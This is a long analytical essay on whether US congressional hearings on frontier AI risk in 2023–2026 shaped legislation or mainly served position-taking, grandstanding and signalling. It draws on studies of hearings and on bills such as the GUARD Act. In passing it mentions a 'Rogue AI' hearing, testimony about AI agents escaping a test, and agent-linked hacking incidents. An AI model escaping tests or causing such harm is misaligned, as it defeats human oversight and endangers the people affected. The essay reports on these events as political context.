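| Senate Commerce draft | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | No bill yet | No public text | Cruz cancelled one | Talks stalled, 29 September |
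| AI Risk Management and Security Act, 2026 | Warner | Unclear | Unclear | None reported | Cruz objected, 29 September |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, October 2026 | Hawley, Murphy | Yes, but Hawley announced it first | Yes, changes to hacking law | None reported | Introduction |
| CLAIM Act | Trahan | No | Similar aim to Ohm's | No | Draft, 7 October |
| Cantwell framework | Cantwell | No bill yet | Several similar proposals | No | Publication, 7 October |

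No item in the table both clearly matches testimony and received a markup. The 2023 outline matches testimony most closely but never became a bill in that form. The Commerce talks, which had the most powerful sponsors, produced no public text.

### What stood in the way

People who wanted a federal law disagreed about whether it should preempt state laws. Cruz thought a federal standard had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. A Democrat who doubts that a federal bill is strong enough has good reason to keep the state laws, because replacing them with a weak federal law could leave the public less protected.

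The dispute over who tests the models affects the duty of care, which would be much weaker if companies could choose friendly testers. According to Stan, Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

Even a Senate agreement would have had to get past Johnson and President Trump. Johnson warned that Congress should not "smother American innovation". Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" in a post that Solender quotes, and he celebrated a voluntary accord with AI executives on the day the talks stalled. Industry's role is harder to judge. OpenAI says it supports federal safety legislation, and its many meetings could have made the draft stronger, weaker or just more workable.

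These obstacles limit what any witness could have achieved. Hobbhahn and Painter might have convinced every senator at the 30 September hearing, but Johnson, Trump, Thune and Cruz did not attend.

### A bill that did move

Hawley's GUARD Act, on children and chatbots, followed testimony on the same subject. At a hearing in September 2025, parents said that chatbots had drawn their children into sexual conversations and in some cases driven them to suicide, and they asked for safeguards. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill the following month with co-sponsors from both parties, according to the Washington Times (2025).

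The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbots disclose that they aren't human, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. Parents watched the vote, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a statement from the senator's office.

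This bill shows the first three signs of influence, although the parents' request was too general to prove that it shaped the text. Hawley may also have planned the bill before he heard from them.

The Risk Evaluation Act is a useful comparison because Hawley and Blumenthal backed both bills and introduced them about a month apart in the same Senate. The children's bill had unanimous committee approval within about six months, while the Risk Evaluation Act was still waiting for a vote after a year. The children's bill had identifiable victims and a remedy that members could explain in a sentence, and frontier AI risk had neither in 2025. It also helped that Hawley and Blumenthal sat on the Judiciary Committee, where they were well placed to get the children's bill onto the agenda.

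### Eighteen hearings on permits

On 3 December 2026, Trump signed a law to speed up permits for pipelines, power plants and other infrastructure. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said his committee had held 18 hearings with 81 expert witnesses to prepare for it (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Floor Remarks on Bipartisan Permitting Reform*, 2026). By contrast, the main count of frontier AI hearings for the same Congress includes three hearings with 11 witnesses, across three committees.

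This is weak support for the lawmaking account, even though Congress studied the problem thoroughly before passing the law. The House was voting on a Senate amendment to a House bill, and Guthrie, the committee's chair, told members that he had concerns about parts of it, including rules on who pays for power lines and when the government can take land for them. If his committee's hearings had determined the text, it would presumably have left out the provisions that worried him.

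The hearings may have had other effects. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026) lists several committee priorities that made it into the final law, including faster environmental reviews, limits on lawsuits, and easier licensing for nuclear and hydropower projects. Witnesses could have suggested some of these to House members, who then passed them on to senators. But energy companies have wanted the same changes for years and could have asked senators for them directly. Distinguishing between these two routes would require comparing the testimony with successive drafts of the bill.

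Preparation could also have made it easier for House members to accept the Senate's bill. Guthrie spoke on the Senate text on 1 December, and it became law two days later. Members who had spent two years on permits could quickly judge which compromises were tolerable. Guthrie also cited the hearings to show that the House had done its work openly, which may have reassured colleagues who had attended none of them.

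A record can also be useful after a law passes. Guthrie agreed with two senators' reading of how the law would affect certain state rules, so he asked to add their exchange to the record. Members do this partly to guide the agencies and judges who will interpret the text. If Congress requires AI developers to take "reasonable" precautions, lawyers will argue about what "reasonable" means, and testimony about how agents escaped from a test could become evidence of what developers should have expected. However, some judges give such material little weight.

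The comparison can't show that 15 more AI hearings would produce an AI law. Permitting reform had the support of the president and a large industry, and members had argued over it for many years. Many hearings may be a sign that leaders already want to pass a bill.

### Is it too early to judge?

Congress often legislates long after memorable testimony. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco in 2009, in a bill by Henry Waxman, who had chaired the hearing. It would have been premature to conclude in 1997 that the hearing had achieved nothing.

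The first Senate hearing on rules for AI was in May 2023, so it is too early to say that the testimony will never matter. But the GUARD Act shows that Congress can move faster when members agree. Delay makes a hearing's influence harder to prove. By 2009, for example, lawsuits, leaked documents and years of campaigning had all changed the politics of tobacco. Supporters of almost any hearing can say that its effects will come later, so it helps to decide now what would count as evidence of influence.

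The bills of this Congress expire in January 2027, and sponsors who reintroduce them will have to decide what to keep. Another liability clause would be weak evidence that the "Rogue AI" witnesses had influence, because Hawley wanted one long before he met them. Rules on incident reporting would be only slightly better evidence, because many people have asked for them. Hobbhahn's request that outside researchers get the same access as a company's employees is more specific. Kokotajlo's proposal to cap the share of computing power that companies spend on AI research is more unusual still, and if it appeared in a bill from a senator who heard him on 30 September, his testimony would be a likely source.

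## Position-taking and signalling

Congress had passed no bill on frontier AI risk by December 2026, and some members may never have expected it to, but they could still have had good reasons to hold hearings. The classic account of those reasons is Mayhew's *Congress* (1974), which assumes that members want to win re-election. Mayhew argued that all members, even those with safe seats, constantly advertise, claim credit and take positions to improve their chances.

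Advertising means making one's name familiar and well liked, with little or no mention of issues. A member who welcomes a witness from the home state during a hearing is advertising. Credit claiming means persuading voters that the member personally caused something they like, such as a new dam. Algara writes in the lecture slides *Introduction to American Politics* that credit claiming works badly for national laws because one member out of 535 can't credibly claim responsibility. Position-taking is what Mayhew called the "public enunciation of a judgmental statement on anything likely to be of interest" to people in politics.

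Position-taking doesn't need a result, because the statement itself is what the member offers voters. If a senator says that AI companies should pay for the damage their agents cause, voters who agree can approve of the senator immediately. If a bill to require this then fails, the senator can blame the party leaders. Credit claiming usually takes a lot of work behind the scenes, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, while a position can be vague or one that almost everyone shares.

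Most research on position-taking has looked at recorded votes, according to *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*. But members had no recorded floor votes on the main frontier AI bills, so hearings were one of the few official places where they could put a stance on the record.

### Stances, speeches and warnings

Position-taking, grandstanding and signalling often happen together, but they need different evidence.

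Hawley took a position in September 2026 when he said that people who make a reckless AI product should be responsible for the harm it causes. He could do that in one sentence and spend the rest of his time asking real questions.

Grandstanding is about how members use their time in a hearing. In October 2021, Ralph Norman, a House Republican, had a turn to question the head of the disaster agency FEMA about Hurricane Ida, but instead gave a speech about crises at the border, in the economy and in Afghanistan. *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (Park 2023) cites this as an example of a member giving up a chance to learn something.

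At Hawley's hearing, the Democrat Andy Kim said that Congress could not rely on voluntary promises from AI companies, a day after their executives had signed some. This signalled to the companies that their promises might not protect them from legislation. A signal like this works only if the companies believe that Congress might act. A transcript is enough to identify grandstanding, but evidence that a signal worked has to come from what the companies do afterwards.

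### How to measure grandstanding

*When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (Ju Yeon Park, 2021) is the most thorough attempt to measure grandstanding. It uses the transcripts of 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016, which contain about a million statements by committee members.

Park drew 3,000 paragraphs from these statements and paid online workers to choose which of two paragraphs sounded more like grandstanding. A paragraph counted as grandstanding if it praised or denounced someone, took a policy position on subjective grounds, or asked a question meant to embarrass a witness. Neutral descriptions and requests for facts or expert opinion did not count. Of 387 people who volunteered, 169 passed a test and did the work. They made 30,000 comparisons, and each paragraph appeared in 20 of them.

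A statistical model then turned the choices into scores. If paragraphs *i* and *j* have scores *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ, the probability that a worker picks *j* is

exp[*b*(*a*ⱼ − *a*ᵢ)] / (1 + exp[*b*(*a*ⱼ − *a*ᵢ)]),

where *b* measures how reliable the worker is. A worker with *b* = 1 would pick the higher-scoring paragraph 73 percent of the time if the scores were one point apart. A worker with *b* = 0 would be guessing.

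Finally, Park trained software on 2,700 of the paragraphs and used it to score every statement. Its scores for the other 300 paragraphs correlated at 0.70 with the workers' scores. The final scale runs from 0 to 100, and statements average 53 with a standard deviation of 15.

The score can't separate grandstanding from position-taking because the definition includes taking a policy position. Hawley's remark about reckless products would probably score high even if he had followed it with ten technical questions, though the questions would lower his average.

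Park's theory is that members grandstand when they have little power to make policy. Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, used the same kind of score to compare hearings about a problem with hearings about a proposed solution or an existing policy. These are the main differences in the two studies:

| Comparison | Difference in score (points) | Study |
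|---|---|---|
| Same member in the minority rather than the majority, divided government | +0.6 | Park |
| Same member in the minority rather than the majority, one party in control | +1.3 | Park |
| Same member on a powerful committee, such as Appropriations, rather than another | +2.5 | Park |
| Same member on a foreign affairs or security committee rather than another | +2.1 | Park |
| Hearings with the most speakers rather than the fewest | +4.2 | Park |
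| Statements by chairs rather than ordinary members | −4.4 | Park |
| Hearings on a problem rather than a solution | +0.65 | Lewallen and colleagues |
| Hearings on a problem rather than an existing policy | +1.4 | Lewallen and colleagues |

Most of these differences are small, even compared with the roughly four points by which a member's average typically varies from one Congress to another. But they fit the theory. Chairs of powerful committees propose most of the bills, which leaves ordinary members little chance to write them, and presidents dominate foreign policy. Chairs, who have the most power over bills, score lowest. Some of that gap may come from routine remarks that only chairs make, since Park removed short procedural statements but kept longer ones.

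Park expects the most grandstanding from members of the minority party when the other party controls both Congress and the presidency. House Democrats were in that position in 2025 and 2026, and their August letter asking for hearings with AI chief executives fits the theory well. Hawley fits it less well, because he chaired his hearing and still made some of its most quotable statements. But Park studied only the House, and a few quotations don't show how a senator spent the whole session.

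Most of the AI hearings explored a problem and had no bill before them, which should have encouraged grandstanding, although their subject should have discouraged it. Lewallen and colleagues found that science and technology hearings had the lowest average grandstanding scores of any issue. They suspected that this was changing, citing a Senate hearing on children and social media on 31 January 2024. Lindsey Graham told Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that he had "blood on [his] hands", while Tom Cotton and Hawley questioned TikTok's chief executive about his citizenship and about China. Hearings on frontier AI probably resembled the older technology hearings at first and became more like the social media ones once companies had a hacking incident to answer for.

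### Fewer witnesses and fewer solutions

Committees have also changed how they use hearings. Lewallen and colleagues studied hearings from 1971 to 2010 and found that the average number of witnesses fell on 16 of 19 issues and the share of hearings about proposed solutions fell on 12. They think these changes leave members more dependent on party leaders to tell them what a bill would do.

They also sorted hearings into "positional" ones, which present one side of a debate, and "exploratory" ones, which present more than one side or offer analysis without opinion. *Congressional dysfunction* (Lewallen, Theriault and Jones, 2016) had reported that members were getting more one-sided information. The later study found a clear increase in one-sidedness on only five issues, including health and trade. In science and technology, by contrast, the share of exploratory hearings rose by about two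 percentage points in each Congress.

So a technology hearing is now less likely to be about a solution, but also less likely to be one-sided. The "Rogue AI" hearing would probably count as exploratory, because the coding rules require only one witness to differ from the others, and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos saw AI mainly as a way to speed up familiar attacks. Under these rules, a hearing can count as exploratory even if no witness opposes the chair's bill.

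Lewallen and colleagues accept that fewer hearings on solutions are not necessarily bad, since Congress also has to keep up with new problems. Their figures can't show that members replaced the lost discussion of solutions with speeches.

### Do voters reward it?

Park's later study compared House members' grandstanding scores with their results in the next election. When a member's average score was one point higher than in their other terms, they won about 0.07 percentage points more of the vote (standard error 0.031, plausible range about 0.01 to 0.13). Park estimates that one extra point is worth almost as much as three more television advertisements in the member's favour.

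Most members don't change their style enough between terms to affect their vote share much. In 72 percent of cases, a member's average score changed by 4.3 points or less from one term to the next, which corresponds to at most 0.3 percentage points of the vote. A ten-point increase would correspond to 0.7 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close race.

Park calls the results correlational. For example, a member might speak more boldly after becoming more popular at home. Park tested this by checking whether the score was also related to the member's vote share in the previous election, and it was not. But the main result became less consistent when Park allowed each member a separate trend over time.

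More grandstanding went with more votes only in hearings where many members spoke, which people were more likely to notice. In quiet hearings, it went with fewer votes. Survey data suggested that the extra votes came from new supporters rather than from higher turnout among existing ones.

Contributions from political action committees, which companies and interest groups use to fund campaigns, rose with a member's record of moving bills but not with grandstanding. That record had no measurable effect on votes. If the same is true in the Senate, a senator could gain votes from a televised attack on an AI company, while passing an AI bill would mainly attract donations.

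Hawley and Blumenthal had little to gain from voters in November 2026 because neither was up for re-election. Hawley had won a six-year term in 2024 and Blumenthal in 2022. They may have wanted attention for other reasons that Park's study didn't measure, including higher office or influence over colleagues.

### Hearings can hurt a president without a law

A hearing held for publicity can still have political effects. Kriner and Schickler (2014), in *Investigating the President*, identified 3,507 hearings between 1953 and 2006 on alleged misconduct in the executive branch. They compared the number of hearing days each month with the president's approval rating, controlling for the economy, wars and other major events.

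Twenty days of investigative hearings in a month, compared with none, lowered the president's approval rating by about 2.5 percentage points, according to *Sustained congressional investigations into the president can seriously erode their popular support* (Kriner and Schickler, 2014), a shorter account of the study. The average month had just over nine days of these hearings. The effect was similar whether or not the president's party controlled Congress.

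Unpopular presidents also attract more investigations, so low approval could be a cause of investigations as well as a result. Kriner and Schickler dealt with this by using only the variation in hearings that came from how many days Congress was in session. This works if the congressional calendar affects approval only through investigations. That assumption is debatable, since Congress also argues with the president about bills and budgets when it is in session.

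They therefore also ran an experiment in April 2011, showing 1,167 Americans different versions of a mock news story about new climate rules under Barack Obama. Of those who read only that the government was preparing the rules, 48 percent approved of Obama's performance. Approval was eight points lower among people who read that a Democratic Senate committee was investigating him for abusing his powers, and 5.5 points lower if it was a Republican House committee, though the second result was only borderline significant. When the same accusation came from "some political observers", approval was 47 percent, almost the same as with no accusation. The participants were younger than the general public, with a median age of 28, but the results suggest that people find a charge more believable when it comes from a committee.

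Kriner and Schickler argue that Congress as a whole benefits when investigations of alleged misconduct lower the president's approval. The member who leads an investigation gets publicity, and Congress gains some leverage over the president. They also counted 9,761 hearings that reviewed the executive branch without alleging misconduct, and those did not lower approval.

Unlike these investigations, most of the AI hearings of 2023 to 2026 dealt with companies, for which pollsters publish no monthly approval rating. A committee's backing could still make an accusation against OpenAI more credible to customers or regulators. If the results on oversight carry over to companies, a hearing about a specific hacking incident should do more damage than one about the principles of regulation. A single morning of hearings is unlikely to do much, however, because the effect on presidents came from many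 days of hearings in a month.

The planned investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department in 2027 is closer to what the study examined. If Democrats spend months accusing officials of misconduct over chip sales, the study suggests that Trump's approval would fall slightly, whether or not a new law passes.

### Signs that a hearing was mainly for visibility

Members' questions are the most direct evidence of whether a hearing is mainly for show. If it is, members should ask few questions whose answers they don't already know, interrupt the replies, and rarely send written questions afterwards. The evidence from the "Rogue AI" hearing was mixed. Rick Scott repeatedly warned about the Chinese Communist Party. According to Roll Call, Ashley Moody, another Republican, asked the witnesses how Congress could write rules on information sharing and incident reporting, which a member needs to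 know to draft a bill.

Clips are weaker evidence of position-taking, because members of Congress routinely post videos of themselves whatever else they are doing. The parts they cut out would be more informative. A clip that ends before the witness answers suggests that the answer didn't matter to the member. A fundraising email quoting a senator's best line would be stronger evidence still, especially if the campaign had prepared it before the hearing.

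Members' later actions can also help show whether they want to pass a law, though introducing a bill can be just another way of taking a position. It would be more convincing if a sponsor recruited members who had opposed the idea, gave up popular provisions to win votes, or let someone else take the credit.

Hawley and Blumenthal are the hardest case, because they did a lot of both. For example, their September 2026 letter asking for a vote on their testing bill went to congressional leaders, who could schedule the vote, but Solender notes that Axios was the first outlet to obtain the letter. The senators may have given it to a reporter to make it harder for leaders to ignore. They may also have wanted the coverage whether or not there was a vote.

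Their wider record makes it unlikely that they sought only visibility. They kept working on AI for more than three years, including long periods when it got less attention, and their move from licences to a testing programme looks like an attempt to win more colleagues' support. But it would take evidence of concessions to the Republicans who controlled the agenda, such as Ted Cruz, to show that lawmaking came first.

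Hawley's behaviour also complicates the division of members into "show horses" and "work horses". He was in the minority at the January 2024 social media hearing and held a chairmanship by 2026. Park found that the same member grandstands more or less depending on the position they hold, so it may be a mistake to look for a single motive behind everything a senator does.

### What happens without cameras

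If senators held hearings only for visibility, they should have little interest in learning about AI in private. Park's mathematical model in *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* makes the comparison more precise.

In the model, a chair and a minority member choose three witnesses between them. They can pick neutral experts, who are right 80 percent of the time, or advocates, who always support one side. Let *q* be the political benefit of inviting an advocate and *d* the level of disagreement between the two members, from 0 to 1. The members may invite only advocates if

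*q* ≥ 0.3(1 − *d*/2),

and they may invite only neutral experts if

*q* ≤ 0.048(1 − *d*/2).

Closing a hearing to the public should lower *q*. If *q* falls to zero, a fully neutral panel becomes possible however much the members disagree. Three neutral experts raise the chance of choosing the right policy from 50 percent to about 90 percent. In the model, that improvement justifies holding a hearing unless the members disagree almost completely.

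But publicity can also be the reason a hearing happens at all. If *q* is high, the chair will hold a hearing with only advocates, from which nobody learns anything. Without cameras, that chair may not hold one.

In 2023, Chuck Schumer held nine private AI Insight Forums for senators. More than 60 senators attended the first, where the guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Schumer moderated, and senators had little opportunity to question the guests directly. The high attendance suggests that senators care about more than being on camera, though some may have come because of who else was there.

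The forums also attracted publicity. Reporters waited outside, and Schumer told them that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether the government should help regulate AI. Hawley stayed away and criticised Schumer for closing the meeting to the public. His objection is reasonable, since voters can't judge what companies tell senators if they never hear it, but refusing to attend was also an effective way to take a position.

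The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024, which recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence and left most of the lawmaking to committees. The roadmap did not lead to a frontier AI law. Private sessions may help senators understand a subject, but the forums provide little evidence that cameras were the main obstacle to legislation.

Bernie Sanders planned a private briefing for senators on 16 September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), senators from both parties were to hear for an hour from Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has warned about the technology's dangers; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the list.

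Stan's article appeared six days before the planned date, so it is evidence only that the briefing was planned, not that it took place or who attended. If ten Republicans attended, that would suggest an interest in learning about the risks that few of them showed in public, while an audience of Democrats who already agreed with Sanders would suggest much less.

Sanders gained some visibility before the briefing took place, because announcing it let him speak publicly of the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". Private meetings give participants less reason to perform, but the organiser can still take a public position by announcing them.

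### Did Congress push companies into the White House accord?

The safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding" came from a closed meeting that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson held with AI executives on 29 September 2026. According to Roll Call, the commitments document states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and lists "layers of controls and audits" that companies should adopt.

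A moral commitment does not create legal liability, whereas Hawley's proposal would let a company harmed by an AI agent sue. The passages that Roll Call quotes include no penalty for a developer that skips an audit.

The accord could still be evidence that signalling worked. Companies sometimes accept voluntary rules to avoid stricter ones, and Congress had given them reasons to worry. Senators were discussing a power to block unsafe models, and Hawley's hearing was a day away. The FRONTIER Act already called for audits, which the accord also lists.

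The timing is weaker evidence than it first appears. By the day of the signing, there was almost no chance of a law before the election, so companies worried about immediate legislation had more reason to sign at the start of the month. They may instead have been thinking about 2027, when they could expect more trouble if Democrats won.

Other sources of pressure were at least as strong, including the hacks and public warnings from AI companies' employees. The accord came only two weeks after Trump's "hoax" post, so something had probably made inaction less comfortable, but public alarm could explain that even without committee hearings.

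In an earlier case, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House on 21 July 2023, four days before a Senate Judiciary hearing on AI rules. The timing fits the signalling account, but the commitments also show that presidents of both parties like agreements they can announce without waiting for Congress.

The signal may even have been the opposite, since an accord gave Johnson and Trump a reason to say that a law was unnecessary. Kim replied to that argument the next day.

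None of this directly links the accord to Congress. Better evidence would be an executive's statement that the hearings influenced the decision to sign, company emails about heading off a bill, or a commitment that copied an unusual demand from a committee, since audits are too common an idea to count. If a committee threatens companies with a specific bill in 2027 and they then strengthen the accord, that change would be much easier to attribute to Congress.

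### Are publicity and lawmaking rivals?

Critics of grandstanding assume it crowds out serious work. This is true within a single turn, because a senator who talks for the full five minutes learns nothing from the witness. Publicity may also weaken the motive to legislate if voters reward speeches without noticing whether bills pass.

The conflict between grandstanding and lawmaking is less clear across a whole term. Park reports a correlation of −0.125 between members' grandstanding and their effectiveness at moving bills. Members who grandstand more are slightly less effective on average, but the relationship is too weak to predict much about any one member's success with bills.

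Sponsors also need attention for their bills. A committee chair has far more bills than time to consider them, and party leaders have little reason to give floor time to a subject that voters ignore. Solender notes that large bipartisan laws most often follow a crisis. After the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Congress passed $1.2 trillion in infrastructure spending, a $280 billion bill on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades. The warnings from AI employees similarly revived interest in bills that members had already written. A hearing can help a sponsor sustain that interest after news coverage declines.

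Some members use both public and private channels. In September 2026, the Democrat Ted Lieu was promoting his kill-switch bill in public while privately asking his party's leaders for a bipartisan select committee on AI, according to Solender.

This reply to the critics is only partly convincing for frontier AI, because public attention can get leaders to consider a bill but can't settle what should be in it. Johnson and Trump still resisted a law in September 2026, when public attention was high. The chatbot bill that advanced had both public attention and a remedy that both parties supported.

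At that point more publicity may do harm. Negotiators have to compromise, and a senator who has said on television that only strict liability is acceptable can't easily vote for a testing programme. Sponsors would probably do best to hold their most dramatic hearings early, before they need concessions from anyone. Hawley held his the day after the Senate talks had stalled, when there was no longer a compromise to disrupt.
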